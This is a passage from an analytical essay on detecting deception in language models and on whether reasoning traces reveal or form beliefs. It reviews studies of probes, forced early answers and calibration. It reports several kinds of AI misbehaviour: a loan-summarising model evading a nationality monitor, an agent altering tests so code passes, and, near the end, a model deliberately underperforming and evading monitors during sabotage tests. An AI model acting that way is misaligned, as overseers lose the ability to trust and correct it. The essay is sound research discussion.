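In the secret-word experiments, researchers could count successes because they had chosen the words. A developer who wants to detect deception in an ordinary model doesn't have this advantage. To measure a detector's accuracy, she needs examples of both deceptive and honest replies, and she must be confident which are which. But to tell them apart, she must know what the model believed and was trying to do, which is what she wanted to learn from the detector. Smith and colleagues argue that this is the main obstacle to progress on detecting deception.

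Wrong labels can make a useless detector look good. Suppose a developer labels 100 replies as deceptive, but 90 of them are role-play and ten are attempts to mislead someone. A detector that recognises only role-play will catch 90% of the labelled cases but none of the attempts to mislead.

The most dangerous cases involve strategic deception, in which a system acts to make someone believe something false, but simpler behaviour can look the same. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may want its owner to think it needs to relieve itself, or it may have learned only that whining opens the door. The owner could test this by seeing whether the dog keeps whining when the owner is obviously sceptical.

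Smith and colleagues discuss a similar ambiguity in a model that summarised loan applications. Training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically. It might have planned to fool the monitor, or picked up a habit of writing critically about some applicants. They think a habit is more likely because the training was so narrow.

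A change of context can also change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to stop claiming to be Qwen. But when a MASK prompt had given Gemini a role, telling it to stop role-playing almost always ended the role. Gemini may have come to believe that it was Qwen, in which case "I am Qwen" was false but honest. This matters for any test that takes a belief from one conversation and looks for a contradiction in another. Ren and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by leaving out prompts that claim to offer new evidence.

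We can often infer what people and animals believe from their actions because we have a good idea of what they want. With a language model, we may be unsure of both its beliefs and its goals. In a conversation, it also only produces text, so there may be no other behavior to compare with what it says.

Smith and colleagues consider several ways around these difficulties. One is to look for statements the model believes are false, regardless of its intentions. Such statements are easier to produce in an experiment than strategic deception. But a developer still has to know what the model believes to distinguish a lie from a mistake, and has to decide how to treat fiction. A detector of false statements would also miss a model that misled people by saying only true things.

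Developers could instead create the belief by training a model on invented documents that treat some claim as true. They would then need to check whether the model believed the claim, using the same questions and tests as for any other belief. This training is especially likely to fail when the claim is implausible. If the developers also train the model to hide the belief, they lose much of the evidence that the model holds it. The models that conceal the user's gender leave more evidence, because what they have learned still affects their other answers.

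When an agent writes code or uses other software, an evaluator can compare what it does with what it says. For example, an agent may claim to have fixed a program when it has only changed the tests so that the program passes. But realistic tasks also allow more explanations for what the agent did, and the most likely one is often a habit that training rewarded. Detecting such behaviour is worthwhile, but success wouldn't show that the detector also works on strategic deception.

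A detector trained on simple lies might also work on strategic ones. Smith and colleagues don't rule this out, but nobody can check without reliable examples of strategic lies. The detector would also need different lies to have something in common inside the model. In an extreme case, a model could be an enormous table of stored replies. Some of those replies might be deceptive, but the table would store them in the same way as the rest.

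The reasoning trace is currently the most practical source of labels. If a model writes that it intends to mislead the user and then does so, a developer can label the reply deceptive with little doubt. Smith and colleagues consider such labels sound for the models of 2025, which needed written reasoning to carry out complicated plans. But a developer who relies on the trace alone will label a deceptive reply honest whenever the model did not write down its plan. A detector that only recognised written plans could then get a perfect score and still miss any model that deceived people without writing one.

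## Does longer thinking reveal a belief or change it?

A reasoning trace often contains one answer near the start and a different one at the end, and people change their answers too. Someone asked for the capital of Turkey may say "Istanbul", pause, and say "no, Ankara". She already knew the capital was Ankara, and the pause let her retrieve it. Someone else may say that 17 × 24 is "about 400" and a minute later say 408. She did not believe it was 408 until she worked it out.

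Longer thinking may retrieve a belief the person already held, in which case the later answer is better evidence of that belief than the earlier one. But if thinking forms the belief, both answers may be honest reports of what the person believed when they gave them.

To tell whether thinking reveals a belief or changes it, a questioner can ask for an answer before the thinking starts. If it matches the final answer, the thinking probably didn't produce that answer. A mismatch is less conclusive, since the person who said "Istanbul" had "Ankara" in memory all along. The questioner can also interfere with the intermediate steps. Someone working out 17 × 24 who takes 17 × 4 to be 78 will get 418, so her answer depends on the steps. With a language model, the questioner can also read the activations before the model writes anything, and compare several runs. In the branching experiment on kidney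 patients, different samples of reasoning led the same model to different probabilities, which suggests that it formed its beliefs while reasoning.

### First answers under pressure

In *Fast logic?*, Bago and De Neys (2017) asked people for an immediate answer to a problem, then showed it again and let them think as long as they liked. In one kind of problem, 995 IT technicians and 5 boxers attend an event, and someone picked at random is strong. Most people say he is probably a boxer, but that is the better guess only if strength is at least about 200 times as common among boxers as among technicians. The other kind asks whether a conclusion follows logically. In "All flowers need water, roses need water, so roses are flowers", the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises, even though it sounds right.

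The four experiments had about 100 participants each. In the first, participants were just told to answer quickly. In the second, they had a three-second deadline, roughly the time other people had needed just to read a problem and click. In the third, they had to remember a pattern of four dots while giving their first answer, and the fourth combined the deadline with the dots. The table shows results averaged across the four experiments, only for problems where the tempting answer is wrong.

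| First answer, then final answer | Group-size problems | Logic problems |
|---|---|---|
| Right, then right | 30.0% | 42.3% |
| Wrong, then right | 10.1% | 6.0% |
| Right, then wrong | 3.2% | 3.6% |
| Wrong, then wrong | 56.7% | 48.1% |

When people's final answer was right, their first answer had also been right 74.8% of the time on the group-size problems and 87.6% of the time on the logic problems. The deadline and the dots did not reduce how often people were right at both stages.

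Each problem had only two options, so some first answers were right by luck. Bago and De Neys reply that people did much better on easy problems, where the tempting answer is correct, such as one about an event with 995 boxers. People's first and final answers were both right on 90% of the easy group-size problems and 73% of the easy logic problems. If people guessed equally often on easy and hard problems, luck can explain at most 10 of the 33 percentage points of right first answers on the hard group-size problems and at most 27 of the 46 on the hard logic problems, so the evidence from the logic problems is weaker.

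The people who switched from wrong to right are harder to interpret. According to a digest by the British Psychological Society, people who were less confident in their first answer tended to reflect for longer and were more likely to change it. Bago and De Neys suggest that a problem can prompt both a logical intuition and a stereotyped one, and that the stronger one determines the first answer. On this account, someone who moves from "boxer" to "technician" already had some grasp of the right answer before reflecting.

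*Single-Heuristic Reasoning* reports that later research also found that time pressure and mental load reduce analytical answers only slightly. But *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition* acknowledges that no known deadline or memory task is certain to rule out deliberation. The problems also rely on rules that many adults have used before, so the finding may not extend to problems like factoring 8,051, which few people could do in three seconds while remembering four dots.

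*Reasoning about climate change* applied the method to opinions as well. People rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with arguments, first immediately and then again after reflection. Opinions like these may have no correct answer to compare the ratings with. The two ratings show how far someone's opinion moved, but not whether it moved towards a view they already held.

### Stopping a model early

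Researchers can cut off a language model's reasoning trace partway and prompt the model to answer immediately. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared these forced answers with probes and with a monitor, a second language model that read the trace so far and named the answer, if any, that the trace indicated. The study tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B on MMLU-Redux, which mainly requires recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which requires graduate-level science.

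On the recall questions, the probes and forced answers often matched the final answer from the beginning, while the monitor could identify it only later. On a question about the meaning of the term "New World Order", the probe gave DeepSeek-R1's eventual answer a probability of over 90% before the model had written any reasoning. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces on these questions, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout.

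On the science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured how much faster the probe's accuracy rose than the monitor's during the trace. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on recall questions and 0.012 on science questions. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so even on the hard science questions, the monitor's accuracy rose more slowly relative to the probe's than it did for DeepSeek-R1.

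These results suggest the models had already retrieved many of the facts before they began to write, but had to work out answers to the science questions. The difference depends on the model. For a small model with 1.5 billion weights, trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, the probe started near chance even on recall questions and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace. A forced answer still requires some computation, so it shows what the model would answer if stopped at that point, which may differ from what the model had stored.

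Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, studied only cases where reasoning helped, excluding questions that a model answered correctly without it. They tested three models on mathematics, logic and science, forcing an answer after every sentence of reasoning. The answer usually settled abruptly. For gpt-oss-20b on mathematics problems, the sentence that raised confidence most typically raised it 4.6 times as much as the next most important one. Gemma 4 often settled after only 13–23% of its reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. Before settling, the models sometimes favoured an answer other than their final one.

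To test whether the written steps mattered, Scalena and colleagues changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning about competition problems.

| Share of numbers changed | Answer unchanged, numbers before the settling point altered | Answer unchanged, numbers after it altered |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The early steps clearly influenced the answer, as we would expect if the model was forming a belief. But the comparison probably exaggerates how much more they matter than later ones. When the researchers altered the early numbers, they also removed all the text that followed, whereas the model could still rely on the intact earlier text when they altered the later numbers. Scalena and colleagues call the later reasoning "epiphenomenal", meaning it has no effect on the answer. That seems too strong, since altering half of its numbers changed 28% of the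 answers.

### From belief to action

An agent may know where it is and still make a bad move. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b navigate a nine-by-nine grid to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. At each step, the model received the whole grid, wrote out its reasoning and chose one of four moves. They recorded 3,194 decisions over 200 runs, and also had the model choose without reasoning.

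They used probes to estimate the model's belief about its position, the key and the door. They also fitted a value model to the model's choices, to estimate the value it assigned to each possible next state. The belief-action gap is the expected value the model loses by not taking the best move, given its decoded belief.

Suppose the probe assigns a 60% probability to one cell and 40% to another. Moving right is worth 2 points from the first cell and nothing from the second, so its expected value is 1.2 points. Moving up is worth 1 point from either cell. If the model moves up, the gap between the two moves' expected values is 0.2 points.

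| Measure | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Uncertainty in the decoded belief (entropy) | 1.494 | 2.085 |
| Probe finds the exact cell | 34.8% | 13.1% |
| Probe is right to within one cell | 95.5% | 60.8% |
| Value model predicts the move | 29.2% | 45.2% |

After reasoning, the model's moves were closer to the beliefs decoded by the probe, but those decoded beliefs were less precise. The probe is too inaccurate to establish that the same is true of the model's actual beliefs. It found the exact cell far more often than the 2.6% expected from guessing, but it was still wrong 87% of the time after reasoning. Less precise decoding also doesn't mean that the model had become less sure of its position. The probe read the last three tokens before the move, where the activations may carry more information about the move and less about the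 position, and the grid remained in the prompt, so the model could still look up where it was.

The value model is a bigger problem, because 29.2% accuracy is only slightly better than the 25% expected from guessing evenly among four moves. Okcu and colleagues also fitted separate value models to the choices made with and without reasoning, then used those models to judge how good the choices were. A value model that predicts the choices better will tend to make them look more sensible, so some of the fall in the gap may come from the better fit. The gap also fell from 0.316 to 0.199 on positions the probes had not seen in training, but that calculation relies on the same value models.

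Forced answers give stronger evidence because they need neither instrument. In 1,276 decisions, the average probability of the move the model eventually made rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the trace to 0.92 in the last quarter. The preferred move typically stopped changing 49% of the way through the trace, after an average of six changes. The preference strengthened gradually, unlike the mathematics answers.

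Okcu and colleagues also asked the model about its surroundings partway through its reasoning. Its preferred move changed 682 times, but whether its answers about the current state were right changed in only 14 of those cases. Reasoning often changed the model's planned move without correcting its answers about the grid. In the three cases they examined where the model walked into a wall, it correctly reported that the way was blocked. Because they asked these questions separately, the answers may include information the model didn't use when choosing its move.

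To test whether the text itself affected the decision, the researchers gave the model the grid from one decision and the beginning of its reasoning from another. On average, the model then gave the move from the other decision a probability of 60–67%, and the move it had originally made on that grid 13–17%. In another test, they added a sentence asserting that the model's second choice was correct. The model always switched when the probability of its eventual move was below 70%, and switched 62.5% of the time when that probability was 95% or higher. A neutral sentence changed its choice in 9.6% of cases.

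These are strong signs that the text helps form the decision, at least for this model on this grid. They also show how easily the model accepts a suggestion, so we can't use them to measure how much each sentence contributes when nobody interferes.

### What more computation does to confidence

A model's stated confidence can change even when its answer doesn't. In an example from *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a model answered "Cleisthenes" to a question about ancient Athens wherever the researchers stopped its reasoning. Its stated confidence rose when the reasoning recalled a supporting fact, fell when it considered Pericles, and rose again when it ruled him out.

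Yoon and colleagues compared six reasoning models with similar models that don't reason at length, on six datasets. The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of the 36 comparisons. Higher accuracy doesn't fully explain this result. On one set of factual questions, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 was less accurate than its counterpart GLM-4 (57.0% compared with 64.0%) but had a lower calibration error (0.21 compared with 0.25).

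Most of these pairs differ in training as well as in how long they think. Qwen3 would be a cleaner test, because the same weights can run with or without extended thinking. But the published results for Qwen3 with thinking exactly match those for another model, QwQ, on all six datasets, which looks like a copying error. Stopping the reasoning models at different points gives better evidence. Their calibration improved steadily as the trace went on, and it got worse when Yoon and colleagues removed the parts where a model explored alternatives or revised its reasoning.

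More thinking doesn't always help a model that already reasons. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at low, medium and high reasoning effort. On GPQA, going from low to high effort raised average accuracy by 10.8% and reduced calibration error by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, accuracy rose only slightly and calibration error rose much more.

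They also looked at questions that the models got wrong at every level of reasoning effort. When every answer is wrong, the calibration error equals the average stated confidence. From low to high effort, it rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude, so the models grew more confident in wrong answers. This subset makes extra reasoning look worse than it is, because it leaves out any justified gain in confidence on right answers. Across all the datasets, more reasoning improved both accuracy and calibration on average.

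The two studies are consistent if thinking improves calibration when it finds evidence for or against an answer. A model that can't recall an obscure fact may only add words in support of its guess. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) gives another example of reasoning making a model worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash had to predict hidden labels in datasets used to test how well it judges confidence. On one dataset, its accuracy fell from 66.9% without reasoning to 62.4% when reasoning was introduced, and was 62.2% with the maximum budget of 24,576 tokens.

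### Does the trace show the belief forming?

On hard questions, a reasoning trace can contain much of the work that produces an answer, but it is a poor guide to when the model reached that answer. In the grid experiment, the researchers could identify a written commitment to a move in 753 decisions. In nearly all of them, the model's preferred move had settled earlier, typically 523 tokens before the written commitment. Scalena and colleagues found that models often kept hedging and rechecking after their answer had settled.

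Some expressions of doubt are genuine. In DeepSeek-R1's answers to recall questions, Boppana and colleagues counted moments when the model backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation. These were less than half as common per step in traces where the probe was highly confident throughout. In one case, the probe first favoured an answer that was correct for an older version of the Python programming language. After the model identified the question as being about Python 3, both the trace and the probe's reading changed. They also found that written doubt tended to follow a shift in the probe's reading for some combinations of model and dataset, and to come first for others.

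Boppana and colleagues point out that training usually rewards the final answer, so it puts little pressure on a model to be brief or to state its conclusion early. Stating the conclusion late can therefore be harmless. A model that could keep incriminating thoughts out of its trace would be more worrying.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning trace and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being caught, and it sometimes evaded monitors during sabotage tasks. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's system card as describing a "substantial decrease" in monitorability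 from earlier models.

OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitors. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text, and Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. The results are therefore better evidence of what Astra can do under such instructions than of what it usually does. They still weaken the case for using traces to label deceptive replies, because that case relied on 2025 models that needed to write out complicated plans.

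Future models may write out less of their reasoning. Astra uses a looped architecture, which can run activations through the same layers several times before producing a token. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were alarmed, mainly because other companies might extend the technique until people could no longer read the reasoning at all. They didn't claim that the loops had necessarily made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor.

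### Reporting the conditions

A questioner who reports a credence should state the prompt as well as the computation budget, because the credence depends on both. Similarly, someone who measures the boiling point of water should record the air pressure.

*CALIBER* (2026) trains models to state their confidence before and after reasoning. The first figure is the model's estimate of how likely it is to solve the problem, and the second is its confidence in the answer it has reached. A model that solves 70% of problems of a certain kind can honestly say 70% before it starts and 95% after finding and checking a solution. These reports would seem contradictory to a reader who didn't know that one was made before reasoning and the other after.

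One test of the rule is whether another questioner who recreates the stated conditions gets about the same answer. Those conditions must include the complete prompt, because small changes in the request can matter. Mei and colleagues gave a fresh copy of each model the reasoning behind the model's earlier answer and asked how confident it was in that answer. Asking the copy to look for flaws generally improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, but made Claude 3.7 Sonnet more overconfident.

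Runs with the same prompt and budget can produce different reasoning, so the questioner should also report how many runs she used and how much the answers varied. If she is asking about one particular agent, she also needs to keep its reasoning trace.

The budget should be the amount of computation the model used, which a token limit may measure poorly. For example, the median trace in the grid experiment was 1,480 tokens, but the longest was 9,733. With a looped model, even a count of the tokens used could leave out much of the computation. For people, the questioner can report the deadline and any memory task, but she can't tell how hard someone thought.

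For some questions, these details make little difference. When Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1 on recall questions as soon as a probe was 95% confident, the model used 68% fewer tokens and kept 97% of its original accuracy. A questioner who gets the same answer at several budgets can report that it was stable over that range.

When longer thinking does change the answer, knowing the budget behind one answer doesn't let a questioner predict the answer at another budget. We can calculate how the boiling point of water changes with pressure, but we have no comparable formula for converting a credence after 500 tokens into one after 5,000. Extra reasoning improved calibration on GPQA and worsened it on SimpleQA, so to learn the belief at a larger budget, the questioner has to let the model think for longer and ask again.
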